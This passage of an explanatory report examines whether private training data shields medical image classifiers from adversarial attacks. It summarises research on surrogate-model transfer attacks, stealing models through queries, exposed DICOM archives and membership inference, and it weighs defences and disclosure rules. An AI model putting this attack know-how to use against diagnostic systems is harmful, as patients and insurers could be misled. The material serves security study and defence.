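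In the experiments with everyday photographs, training from random weights reduced accuracy on skin images from 87.7% to 79.2% but barely changed it on retinal scans or chest X-rays. These networks trained for six times as many rounds as the pre-trained ones. Patterns computed from photographs worked less well against them on skin images and chest X-rays, changing 50% and 22% of answers at twice the earlier strength. On retinal scans, the patterns still changed 75% of answers at that strength, so some of the weakness comes from the design of the network or from the task.

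Developers could also pre-train an encoder on a private archive of unlabelled medical images, so that outsiders can't download it. The paper that reported the photograph experiments proposed this but didn't test it. The pathology results give some reason to doubt that it would work, since a pattern computed on one developer's encoder also damaged encoders from other developers.

Adversarial training can make an inherited encoder more resistant to attack, but often makes it much less accurate on clean images. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, cite an earlier method that raised accuracy on altered images from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered it on clean images from 82.0% to 68.7%. Their own defence combines two adversarially trained public encoders with a third that the developer trains on local, unaltered data, and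 gives more weight to whichever encoder is most confident.

On CIFAR-10, this method raised average accuracy under attack from 22.4% to 78.3%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. A test on animal photographs, which removed one component at a time, showed that the locally trained encoder mainly improved clean accuracy, raising it from 84.5% to 91.7%. It raised accuracy under attack only from 72.5% to 74.7%. The private data therefore mostly restored clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, while the public encoders provided most of the resistance to attack.

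Lei and colleagues used no medical images, and their defence has to run three encoders for every input. In their main tests, the attacker prepared the alteration on only one of the two public encoders. An attacker who suspected such a defence could prepare the alteration on several encoders at once. Wang and colleagues tried this with pathology models and found that the resulting patterns worked more evenly across encoders that hadn't been used to make them.

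## How an outsider can obtain the data or do without it

Private training data protects a medical AI only if the attacker can't get the developer's images and labels. Medical data leaks often, and many outsiders hold some of it legitimately. An attacker who can see the model's outputs may not need the data.

### Breaches and open image servers

Bortsova and colleagues cited a 2020 investigation by the security company CybelAngel, which found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a report by Huq and Alves for the security company Trend Micro, repeats the figure but dates it to 2024.

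Such servers use DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images, which supports passwords and encryption but requires neither. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scan in January 2026 found 3,979 DICOM servers that accepted connections from anyone. That count excludes decoys and other false signals, which made up 39% of the apparent total. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't try to open any records.

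*Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 scan that went further by requesting one patient record from each server and noting only whether the request succeeded. It succeeded on 1,780 servers, and that count is probably the better guide to how many archives a stranger could read. Neither study counted images. *DICOMHawk* (2026) takes its total from an earlier survey, which found over 43.5 million patient records on nearly 4,000 devices.

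Strangers look for these archives. Brüggemann and colleagues ran a decoy server for nine months and logged 3,425 DICOM requests, about 12% of which searched for patient records instead of just testing the connection. Some of the traffic came from companies that routinely index the internet, so it is unknown how many of the senders intended to steal data.

Breaches of all kinds of health records affect far more people. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* lists 663 American breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 500 people. Together they affected about 243 million people, including 192 million in a single incident, and 81% of the breaches involved hacking or similar IT incidents. For 2025, The HIPAA Journal's *Largest Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025* lists 772 breaches affecting 139.7 million people, as of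 June 2026. These totals include breaches of names, bills and other records without images, so they are a poor guide to how many scans attackers obtained.

### Would stolen images be the development data?

Stolen images usually wouldn't be the developer's training data. If they come from a hospital unconnected to the developer, they show different patients from those in the target's training data, a case the claim already covers. The theft gives the attacker a larger dataset, but the developer's data are still private.

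The condition is not met if the images come from the developer or from a hospital that supplied the developer. Even then, a hospital archive would contain many patients whose images the developer never used, and it might lack the developer's labels. Huq and Alves point out that DICOM files can include diagnosis codes and the reason for the scan, so attackers could often make rough labels. If the developer had specialists grade every image again, its labels would be better than these.

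The earlier toy example can show how much it matters that the attacker doesn't know which images the developer chose. Suppose the surrogate learns from an archive of M images that includes all N of the target's. Part of the sampling noise is then common to both models, and a change of length 1 raises the target's loss by about

√(|u|² + v/M)

The table uses the earlier values (|u|² = 1 and v/N = 1).

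| Surrogate's images | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly the target's N images | 1.41 |
| An archive of 4N that includes them | 1.12 |
| An archive of 4N from other patients | 0.89 |
| N images from other patients | 0.71 |

By this calculation, an attacker with the right archive does more harm than one with an equally large archive from elsewhere, but less than one who knows exactly which images to use.

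Some open servers may hold development data. Of the 3,627 servers that Huq and Alves found in late 2025, 1,119 ran on commercial cloud services. They write that the 129 on Google's cloud included research and AI applications, but they didn't connect to the servers, so they couldn't confirm what the servers stored or whether anyone had trained a clinical system on that data.

A theft from the developer would be worse, since images, labels and finished models may be on the same systems. In June 2026 the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk disclosed that someone had accessed a limited number of its internal systems. The hackers claimed to have 30 trained AI models, 70 datasets and 494 gigabytes of microscopy images, according to TechRepublic's *Ozempic Maker Novo Nordisk Confirms Security Incident After $25M Hacker Demand*. Insurance Journal's *Hacking Group Claims Major Hack of Novo Nordisk and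 Attempted $25M Extortion* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the data. The microscopy images appear to come from drug research, not from a diagnostic system, but a similar theft from a maker of diagnostic software could give the attacker the model's weights, which would make a surrogate unnecessary.

### People who already hold the data

The claim doesn't cover hospital staff, software vendors or research partners with legitimate access to a developer's images, so a developer who relies on it needs to know how many of them there are.

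Official breach figures don't show how often outsiders obtain enough medical data to train a surrogate model. The HHS Office for Civil Rights received 74,299 reports of smaller breaches in 2024. The most common type was unauthorised access or disclosure, which can include honest mistakes as well as misuse by malicious insiders, and the information was most often on paper. These breaches affected fewer than five people each on average, far too few to train a surrogate.

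In federated learning, each hospital keeps its own images but normally receives a copy of the shared model to train. A dishonest participant can keep that copy and use its weights to prepare a white-box attack without seeing another hospital's scans. Keeping the images at each hospital therefore protects patients' confidentiality much better than it protects the model from participants.

Li and colleagues showed that a few participants can also prepare damaging attacks using only their own images. This may be harder for hospitals, because their patients and scanners vary more than the data in the experiment, which were random portions of one photograph collection. A participant who has kept the shared model wouldn't need this method.

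### Copying the model through its answers

An attacker who can submit images to the target and see its answers can use those answers as labels to train a surrogate model. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of model copying, credits Papernot and colleagues with first showing that an attacker could copy a model this way and use the copy to prepare adversarial examples. Their method needed only the target's predicted labels. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) reports that over 84% of the altered inputs misled the target in a test on remotely hosted networks.

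Private training data gives little protection here because the attacker learns from the finished model's answers. The developer's training images influence how that model classifies every new image, including the attacker's. Richards and colleagues also write that an attacker who queries a model implicitly gains information about its whole training set.

The toy example makes the difference clearer. Suppose the attacker collects Q images and labels them with the target's answers. The surrogate is now learning to imitate the target, quirks included, so its gradient is the target's own gradient plus some noise of average squared length v/Q. The cosine between the two gradients is

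cos θ ≈ |g_T| / √(|g_T|² + v/Q)

The table compares this attacker with one who gets labels from somewhere else, such as a doctor.

| Attacker's images | Rise, labels from elsewhere | Rise, labels from the target |
|---|---|---|
| N/10 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| N | 0.71 | 1.15 |
| 4N | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.41 |

An outsider who trains a surrogate on the target model's answers can approach the full white-box effect of 1.41 instead of stopping at 1.00. This calculation probably overstates what the attacker can achieve, because it assumes that an answer about an unfamiliar image improves the surrogate as much as a correct label on a typical one.

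### Recent copies of medical models

Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, tried this on two ultrasound classifiers, one for gallbladder cancer and one for COVID-19. The attacker could make 5,000 queries, saw only the top answer to each, and had no access to the target's training images. For the gallbladder model, the queries came from a public collection of 64 ultrasound videos.

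The copy that matched the gallbladder model most closely gave the same answer on 80% of test images. The reported percentages suggest a test set of 122 images, so the 80% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Two unrelated classifiers with the same accuracies as the model and this copy (90% and 73%) would both be right on about 66% of images, so the copy seems to have learned some of the model's behaviour. A different copy was 77% accurate, compared with 70% and 68% for two radiologists.

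The target's entire dataset had only 1,255 images, so the attacker could obtain about four times as many labelled images. Small private datasets are common in medicine, and an attacker with a modest query allowance may easily collect more labelled images than the developer has.

In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) copied a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They queried it with no medical images, only everyday photographs from CIFAR-100, which they altered to make the model's reports more varied. They tested the copy on real X-rays and scored its reports by how well the findings matched those in radiologists' reports.

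A copy that began as a general-purpose model reached about 75% of the target's score on each of two X-ray collections. A second copy reached 90% and 99%, but it had the target's design and apparently kept the part of the target already trained to read X-rays. The 75% figure is therefore more relevant to an outsider with no medical data. The target scored only 20.7 and 26.1 out of 100, so a copy could come close to it and still write poor reports.

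Both studies measured how well the copies performed, not how often images altered using a copy fooled the original. Shen and colleagues' method, which used the copy to work out how to alter the photographs, produced better copies than an earlier method that left them unaltered. This hints that the alterations also affected the original, although the more varied photographs might have helped for other reasons.

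There is good evidence that outsiders can make useful copies of medical models without private data, but weaker evidence on how dangerous those copies are as surrogates. A developer could test this with fairly little effort by copying their own model within a realistic query limit and using the copy to attack the original.

### Attacks that need no surrogate

Some attackers use the target model's answers to adjust one image until the diagnosis changes, without building a copy of the model. According to the review of earlier work in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, such attacks can match white-box ones if the queries are efficient. The attacker doesn't need the target's training data because they measure its response directly.

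The attacker needs even less if the weights are available. Some developers publish them, and others install the model on customers' machines, where someone may be able to extract them. Raj and colleagues downloaded their gallbladder target, already trained, from its developers. They treated it as hidden for the experiment, but a real attacker could have downloaded it too. Publishing a model trained on private scans may benefit science and patients, but it removes whatever protection the private scans provided against this attack.

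### Limiting and monitoring queries

Developers can make a model harder to copy by limiting who can query it and how often. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) recommends both measures, along with watermarks (hidden marks that help an owner recognise a stolen model). Watermarks are mainly useful against a competitor who sells the copy, because the owner can't inspect a copy that an attacker keeps private.

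How well a query limit works depends on who the attacker is. A patient with one scan a year will never make 5,000 queries. A clinic that legitimately sends 50 images a day would make that many in 100 working days, and a limit strict enough to prevent this would also block the clinic's normal work. An attacker using several accounts would need less time.

Monitoring may help where limits don't. Everyday photographs sent to a chest X-ray system are easy to recognise and reject, which should block the kind of copying Shen and colleagues demonstrated. The ultrasound frames in Raj and colleagues' experiment would look normal one at a time, but thousands of frames from 64 videos would include many near-duplicates. An attacker who keeps adjusting one image also sends a long series of near-duplicates. A developer who logs submissions could look for both patterns, though an attacker could spread the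 queries out over time or mix them with ordinary work.

Many systems return a probability for each diagnosis, but a developer could give users less information by showing only the most likely diagnosis. This isn't enough, because Raj and colleagues' copies succeeded under that restriction. They also tested three defences that deliberately distort the target's output. None consistently reduced the accuracy of the copies across copying methods, and when a defence did reduce it, the target usually became less accurate too. Few hospitals would accept a less accurate diagnostic system to make it harder to copy.

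The best protection is to keep outsiders from seeing the model's outputs. Outsiders can't query the pain-assessment system in the example from Richards and colleagues, so a patient who wants to fool it must prepare the attack on a surrogate model trained on other data. Private development data is most valuable in systems like this. An insurer's image classifier is partly exposed, because a doctor who submits claims learns the outcomes, but slowly, and a suspicious claim may attract attention.

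### What a model reveals about its training data

A trained model can also leak information about the patients whose data it learned from. Researchers have mostly studied membership inference, in which an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to make slightly more confident predictions on records from their training data, and the attacker looks for that extra confidence.

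In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues tested this on seven medical datasets, including X-rays, skin photographs, heart recordings and emergency-department records. They trained 200 models on random halves of each dataset to measure each patient's risk separately. The attack did little better than guessing across all records together, but it was almost always right for a few patients.

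Larger models exposed more people. On the skin photographs, the smallest model left no patient highly exposed (an attack AUC of 0.95 or more). The largest, which had been pre-trained on over 14 million everyday images, left about one patient in ten highly exposed. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that models trained on small hospital groups often memorise more of their records.

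Knolle and colleagues also attacked two openly available chest X-ray models, using a third public model for comparison. The attack AUC was 0.61 for one and 0.65 for the other. But each model's training records came from one collection and the records it hadn't seen came from another, so differences between the collections may explain part of this modest success. The attack needs only one query per record, so a limit on queries would do little to stop someone interested in a single patient. Federated learning doesn't help either, because the attack works on the finished model.

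*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that infers whether data was used to train ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on hospital notes. The attack reached an AUC of 0.90 for single records and 0.99 for patients when it combined all of a patient's notes.

Membership inference is a serious matter for patients, but it is of little use for building a surrogate because it produces no new images. It could only help an attacker who already had a large stolen archive and wanted to pick out the part the developer used. In the toy example, even perfect sorting would raise the effect of the attack only from 1.12 to 1.41. The real gain would be much smaller, because membership inference does little better than guessing on most records.

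Recovering the training data itself would be more useful. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that medical language models can reproduce details of individual patients from their training text, and that rare or unique passages are the most vulnerable. But scattered passages of text don't provide the thousands of labelled scans needed to train an image surrogate. An attacker with enough access to extract scans one by one would probably do better to copy the model directly.

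Developers can reduce this leakage with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model. In Knolle and colleagues' tests, stronger privacy settings made patients harder to identify. Differential privacy isn't designed to prevent copying, because copying a model means imitating its general behaviour, which doesn't require recovering any patient's record.

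## Secrecy as a defence: arguments and costs

Security engineers have long distrusted defences that depend on outsiders' ignorance. The classic objection comes from the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who in 1883 listed the properties a military cipher should have. One was that the system had to remain secure even if an enemy captured it. Only the key had to stay secret, and users had to be able to change it whenever they liked.

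Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography is that a system should stay secure even if its design gets out. It doesn't require anyone to publish the design. Many people know how a widely used system works, and sooner or later one of them will talk or lose a copy. A short key is easier to guard than a whole design, and if it leaks, users can choose a new one.

### Can a dataset serve as a key?

A private training dataset lacks most of what makes a cryptographic key useful. A developer might still compare the two, arguing that the network design and training method can be public as long as nobody else has the images.

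Private training data is very hard to replace. If the images leaked, the developer would have to collect thousands of new ones, pay specialists to label them, and retrain and retest the model, and might need a regulator's approval for the change. The old model would probably stay in use in the meantime.

Private training data also differs from a cipher key in that an attacker can do much of the damage with the wrong dataset. With a modern cipher, a key that is wrong in a single bit produces gibberish. In the retinal experiment by Bortsova and colleagues, an attacker using a surrogate trained on other patients' images still did about 71% of the damage when the network designs matched. Other hospitals and public collections hold such images.

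No one can calculate how much work secret training data adds for an attacker, either. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a cryptographer can calculate how long it would take to try them all. That calculation doesn't work for a dataset, because the attacker doesn't have to guess the images and needs only a model that makes similar errors. A better attack method could also suddenly reduce the protection.

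By Kerckhoffs's standard, then, private data is a poor foundation for security. Good ciphers meet that standard because they stay secure when everything except the key is public. No accurate image classifier is known to meet it, and an attacker who has a classifier's weights can usually defeat the classifier. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) accept that security shouldn't rest on obscurity alone, but add that obscurity often helps in practice. It is probably most useful for a developer to ask how much secrecy adds to other defences and what drawbacks it has.

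### Training against the attacks that remain

The best-developed argument for secrecy is that it can serve as a first layer of defence. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, argue that researchers have spent too much effort on attackers who know everything. Defending against such attackers greatly reduces accuracy, and developers can stop many of them with a smaller loss by hiding the weights, returning only the top answer and watching for suspicious queries. They propose using these measures first, then training the model to resist the attacks that still get through.

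In their view, the main remaining threat is an attacker who downloads a public model for the same task and uses it as a surrogate. They assume this attacker doesn't know the target's weights or training data, can't make the many queries a query attack needs, and can't train or fine-tune a network.

Their defence, PubDef, uses the same public models. The developer prepares altered images on a few of them and trains the new model to classify both the altered and the original images correctly. The training loss is

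L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(f(x_adv,i), y)

where x_adv,i is the image altered by attack i, and πᵢ is the weight the developer gives to that attack. Ordinary adversarial training has to compute new alterations as the model changes. PubDef can prepare them once in advance, which roughly halves the training time in the example that Sitawarin and colleagues give.

This design came from treating the problem as a game. In a simple version, the developer trains four models, each against attacks from a different public model, and chooses among them at random. If both sides play as well as possible, accuracy under attack is 73%. A single model trained against all four attacks reached 90.4% to 96.3%, depending on the attack.

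The main test combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods. The reported accuracy is for the most damaging of the 264 combinations. The table gives the ImageNet results as percentages.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Best earlier adversarially trained model | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |

The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 62%. PubDef was trained against only three of the public models and one attack method, so its training did not include most of the 264 attacks. Its accuracy was 70.6% against the attacks used in training.

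The comparison somewhat favours PubDef, because the earlier model's developers had trained it to resist white-box attacks, which are harder to stop. PubDef's accuracy falls to zero under a white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, an attack using 1,000 queries reduced its accuracy from 96.1% to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the inputs raised accuracy under the query attack to 79.8%, but lowered clean accuracy to 88.9%. PubDef therefore depends on secret weights and limited queries much more than an adversarially trained model does.

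PubDef's dependence on secret training data is less clear. Under the threat model, the attacker doesn't know the training set, but the target was trained on standard public datasets, and most of the 24 public models were presumably trained on the same ones. The results show what a developer can achieve even when the surrogate and target share much of their training data. They don't measure what private data would add, and none of the images were medical.

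### Can attackers train their own models?

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that an attacker might be unable to train a surrogate, either because no suitable public training set exists or because the work needs more expertise and computing power than the attack is worth. They concede that a determined, well-funded attacker could probably manage it.

The argument about expertise has weakened much since 2023. Fine-tuning an image classifier is a routine programming task with many published examples, and by late 2026 an AI coding agent can do most of it for someone who has never trained a network. The agent's developer would also find it hard to block such requests, because training a surrogate to detect diabetic eye disease looks exactly like ordinary medical research. Computing power is not much of an obstacle either, since the damaging pattern for pathology models described earlier took about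 13 minutes to produce on one graphics card.

The argument about data is stronger. An agent can find and prepare public images, but it can't produce real scans that nobody has released. Public collections are already large enough for common tasks such as reading chest X-rays, but an attacker may still have nothing to train on for a rare disease or a new type of scanner. As expertise becomes easier to obtain, data becomes the scarcer resource, so keeping it private becomes relatively more valuable in those cases.

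PubDef may not fail just because the attacker can train a model, since the attacker's surrogate is in some ways just another model that the defence hasn't seen. However, an attacker who knew about the defence could train the surrogate the same way PubDef was trained. None of the 24 public models had been trained like this, and a different experiment suggests that imitating the defence's training helps the attacker.

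### Hiding whether a model is defended

Fenaux and colleagues tested nine transfer attacks on 181 models that classify everyday photographs. Some models were ordinary and others had defences. Most of the defended models came from a public benchmark of resistant models. The table gives the average percentage of images that the targets misclassified. The defended surrogate ranked in the middle for resistance to white-box attack.

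| Images | Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |

On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. Earlier evaluations had mostly used undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended surrogate raised the error of defended targets by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2.

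An attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target has a defence. To work out how much, Fenaux and colleagues modelled the choice as a game in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. Each side chooses "defended" or "undefended". If the defender keeps its choice secret, both sides effectively choose at the same time, but if the defender announces it, the attacker can respond. The difference in the error rate between these two games measures how much the defender loses by announcing its choice.

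One of their examples uses an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet. The table gives the target's error rate as a percentage.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

A defender who has to announce a choice will pick "defended". The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who can keep the choice secret does best to pick at random. If q is the probability of using an undefended target, the defender wants the attacker to gain nothing by switching surrogates:

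58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so openness raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Across the nine attacks and two collections, openness raised the error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of 18 cases and did not raise it in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, openness raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not raise it on CIFAR-10.

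Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, but their results suggest that the harm is only a third of a point for a developer who defends the model. To gain even that much, the developer would have to leave the model undefended about one time in five, which would be hard to justify to a hospital. Secrecy matters much more for an undefended model, where a matching surrogate roughly doubled or tripled the error rate. But attackers who know nothing may well start with an ordinary surrogate, so the developer of an undefended model can't count on them guessing wrongly.

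The secret in this game is whether the model has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues assume that an attacker can get the training data, because it usually comes from public sources. The small loss they found from openness about the defence therefore doesn't show how much a developer would lose by publishing a private dataset.

### Advice to medical developers

Bortsova and colleagues recommend secrecy only alongside explicit defences, such as adversarial training or software that detects altered images. They note that all these defences are only partly effective, and that an attacker who knows about a detector can often get round it. Making the target harder to imitate should therefore add some protection.

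For systems that users have both a motive and an opportunity to manipulate, they advise developers to limit the published details of the network design and its starting weights, and to withhold the names of any public datasets used in development and detailed information about the patients, scanner types and imaging protocols. They also recommend using less public data and fewer standard components, for instance by designing a new network or starting from random weights, provided this doesn't make the system much less accurate or much slower to develop.

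They want developers to keep the evaluation methods and a description of the evaluation data public, because otherwise it would be harder to check that the system is safe and works as well as it should. This limit on secrecy is sensible, since an attacker learns little about the training data from a well-separated test set. Keeping the training data secret still leaves outsiders with less information about why a system fails.

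### The cost in accuracy

Keeping existing private data private does not reduce a model's accuracy, but turning down public images or pre-trained weights that would have improved the model does.

In the earlier experiments, clean AUC fell by between 0.06 and 0.09 when Bortsova and colleagues cut the training data of their pre-trained networks to a tenth. A developer with 4,000 private chest X-rays who refused to add 40,000 public ones might lose about that much. The loss would probably be smaller if the public images came from very different patients or scanners. A developer of a retinal system might gain little protection from using only private images, since the small pre-trained retinal model was still very vulnerable to an attacker who had none of its training images.

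Patients bear a loss of accuracy every day, whereas an attack may never come. The ImageNet results for PubDef can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that attackers alter a share a of all images using the strongest attack, and that every error does equal harm. PubDef and an undefended model are then equally accurate overall when

80.4(1 − a) = 78.6(1 − a) + 63.0a

which gives a = 2.8%, or about one image in 36. For the earlier adversarially trained model, with its clean accuracy of 63.0%, attackers would have to alter about 32% of images before the defence paid for itself.

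No medical system is known to face attacks at anything like these rates. But the calculation undervalues defences in one respect, because fraudsters choose the cases where a wrong answer is worth most, and a visible success could attract others. A developer might reasonably accept a loss of a point or two in a system that approves insurance payments, but not in one that screens for cancer and gives nobody a reason to cheat. Bortsova and colleagues likewise say the acceptable loss depends on how likely an attack is and what it would do.

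### What outsiders can no longer check

Secrecy about training data also makes bias harder to find. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains the problem in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). A model can learn to recognise a particular scanner or hospital instead of the disease if the developer photographed all the diseased cases with the same instrument, or if a ruler appears in the pictures of melanomas. A model trained on foreign data may also perform poorly in the United States if patients or medical practice differ.

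Testing can miss such faults if the test images contain the same misleading clue as the training images. The FDA therefore wants to know where both sets came from, and generally expects the test data to come from different sites than the training data. Outside researchers need similar information, because someone who tests a chest X-ray system on a public collection without knowing that the developer trained on it will probably overestimate how well the system works.

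Without the images, other researchers also can't repeat the training or check the labels for mistakes. They can still test the finished model on their own patients if the developer lets them query it, but an attacker would want the same access. By contrast, Bortsova and colleagues used public images and released their code and models, so anyone can investigate the duplicated figures in their supplement. A developer with private data could let a few trusted testers do similar checks under contract, though this gives less assurance than letting anyone try.

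### Disclosure to regulators, users and the public

A developer can tell a regulator something without publishing it. The FDA draft asks for different information for different readers, as the table shows.

| Reader | What the draft asks developers to describe |
|---|---|
| FDA reviewers | Names of clinical sites, collection dates, dataset size, patient characteristics, scanners and imaging protocols, labelling methods, and how the developer separated training from test data |
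| Users, through the labelling | Data sources, study sites, sample size, demographics, how experts established the correct diagnosis, and the general type of model |
| The public, through a summary | Size and source of the development and test data, demographics, the class of model, and how the developer kept the test data independent |

Under the draft, developers would describe their training data but would not need to publish the images. They may leave patient identifiers, trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public summary. This exception could cover some details that help an attacker, but a developer who used it to withhold everything would defeat the purpose of the summary.

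Labelling for users is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because its intended readers may include an attacker, such as a dermatologist who wants to cheat an insurer. Bortsova and colleagues would withhold detailed information about patients and protocols, while the FDA wants users to know enough about the training data to judge whether the device suits their patients. The agency also notes that suitable information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, so openness may benefit the developer too.

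These recommendations are not legally binding, but the law does require a public summary for most authorised devices. The FDA put a final version of the guidance on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. AI guidance is also among its priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further in letting authorities demand access to the training data of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Authorities can do this when they need the data for their work, and they must protect trade secrets. Developers must also keep technical documents that describe where the data came from and how they selected and labelled it. Users receive information about the training data where appropriate, but the Act doesn't require medical device developers to publish the dataset.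 These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the following month it proposed taking medical devices out of most of the Act's direct requirements.

### What cleared devices disclose

American developers have published much less than the FDA draft recommends. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023.

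| Information reported | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size of the study | 323 | 46.7% |
| Location of study sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Assessment of bias | 60 | 8.7% |
| Demographics of participants | 31 | 4.5% |

These figures describe the studies behind the devices, so they don't show how many developers disclosed their training data. They also predate the draft guidance, and the number of devices has nearly doubled since. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counted 1,357 devices up to December 2025.

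Security is unlikely to explain much of this lack of disclosure. Bortsova and colleagues want developers to keep information about how a device performed in a study, and on whom, public. Outside reviewers also depend on this information. For example, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* assessed devices listed up to August 2024 using only public information. A developer could publish far more about testing without making a transfer attack much easier.

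### How much a description helps an attacker

Describing a dataset reveals much less than releasing it. A description can help an attacker find images from similar patients and scanners, but it can't reveal the quirks of the particular images used to train the target model. Naming a public collection is different, because the attacker can then download those images.

The table uses the earlier toy example, with |u|² = 1 and v/N = 1, to show how much a change of length 1 raises the target's loss. The first row assumes a cosine of 0.6 between the common parts of the two populations' gradients.

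| What the attacker has | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|
| N images from a different population | 0.42 |
| A good description, used to find N images from the target's population | 0.71 |
| The name of a public collection that supplied a quarter of the target's images | 0.89 |
| All N of the target's images | 1.41 |

By this calculation, knowing the name of the public collection helps the attacker more than even a very good description of the private data. The second row is also close to the best result an attacker could get from a description with N images, since the attacker still has to find those images and hospitals rarely share scans with outsiders.

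Withholding the name of a public dataset may not give much protection, because many tasks have only a few large public collections and an attacker can train on all of them. A developer who publishes the demographics, sites and scanners behind a private dataset but keeps the images secret would lose some protection against outsiders but keep the protection that depends on the images. The FDA could still receive the full description, including the names of any public collections, in the confidential part of the application.

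## How to test a claim that private data protects a system

To test a developer's claim that private training data protects a diagnostic system, someone has to attack the system both with and without that data and compare the harm done. Accuracy on ordinary scans can't settle the claim because it doesn't measure how the system performs under attack.

### A claim that a test can contradict

Most published defences against adversarial examples fail soon after they appear. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, blame this largely on the difficulty of testing them. They want every defence to come with a threat model precise enough that some experiment could prove the defence wrong. "Our data are private, so our system is safer" is too vague for that. A testable version names the attacks, the perturbation budget and a number:

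G = AUC when the surrogate learned from other images − AUC when it learned from the target's own development data

Both terms are the target's AUC under attack. To measure them, a tester trains one group of surrogates on the target's own data and another on an equal number of different images, then uses each group to attack the same target on the same test images. The labels, image preparation, network design, starting weights and training procedure should be the same for both groups. Only the developer, or someone the developer trusts with the data, can train the first group.

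The different images should ideally show other patients from the same source. Holding back a random share of patients leaves fewer for training the product. Scans that the same hospital made after development ended can serve as a substitute without reducing the training data, provided the scanners and patients haven't changed much.

G also needs a margin of error. The retinal test set of Bortsova and colleagues had 10,644 images. If a fifth of them show disease, a standard formula gives a 95% margin of about 0.015 for an AUC near 0.5. With 300 images, the margin is about 0.08. For the difference between two AUCs, it rises to about 0.12, or somewhat less if both attacks use the same images. A hospital with 300 test images could therefore miss an effect as large as the one in the retinal experiment.

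Training more surrogates reduces the error in G caused by variation between training runs, but adding test images doesn't. Suppose the attacked AUC has a standard deviation of 0.05 across surrogates. With five surrogates on each side, the margin of error for G would be about 0.07, and with twenty it would be about 0.03. Bortsova and colleagues trained one network per combination, so nobody can calculate this margin for their results. If the margin around G includes zero, the test hasn't shown that private data helps.

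### The test grid

The tester should train surrogate models on at least four kinds of data, because outsiders differ in what they can get.

| Surrogate's training data | Attacker it represents | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own development data | Someone who has obtained the data | (baseline) |
| Other patients from the same source | An outsider with the best possible substitute | The effect of lacking the exact images |
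| Another hospital's scans | An outsider with a different archive | The effect of different patients, scanners and labelling |
| The closest public collection | Anyone who can download it | The effect of relying on what is freely available |

The first three rows should use equal numbers of images. For the public collection, the tester should also train on everything available, as a real attacker would.

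Each row needs four versions, because the surrogate's design and starting weights can each match the target's or differ. Networks of different designs can't share weights, so their starts count as matching if both were pre-trained on the same general collection. With five training runs per combination, the grid takes 80 runs, which is practical if most only fine-tune an existing network. Testing only one combination could easily mislead. In the lymph-node experiment, for instance, private data helped far more when the designs matched than when they differed.

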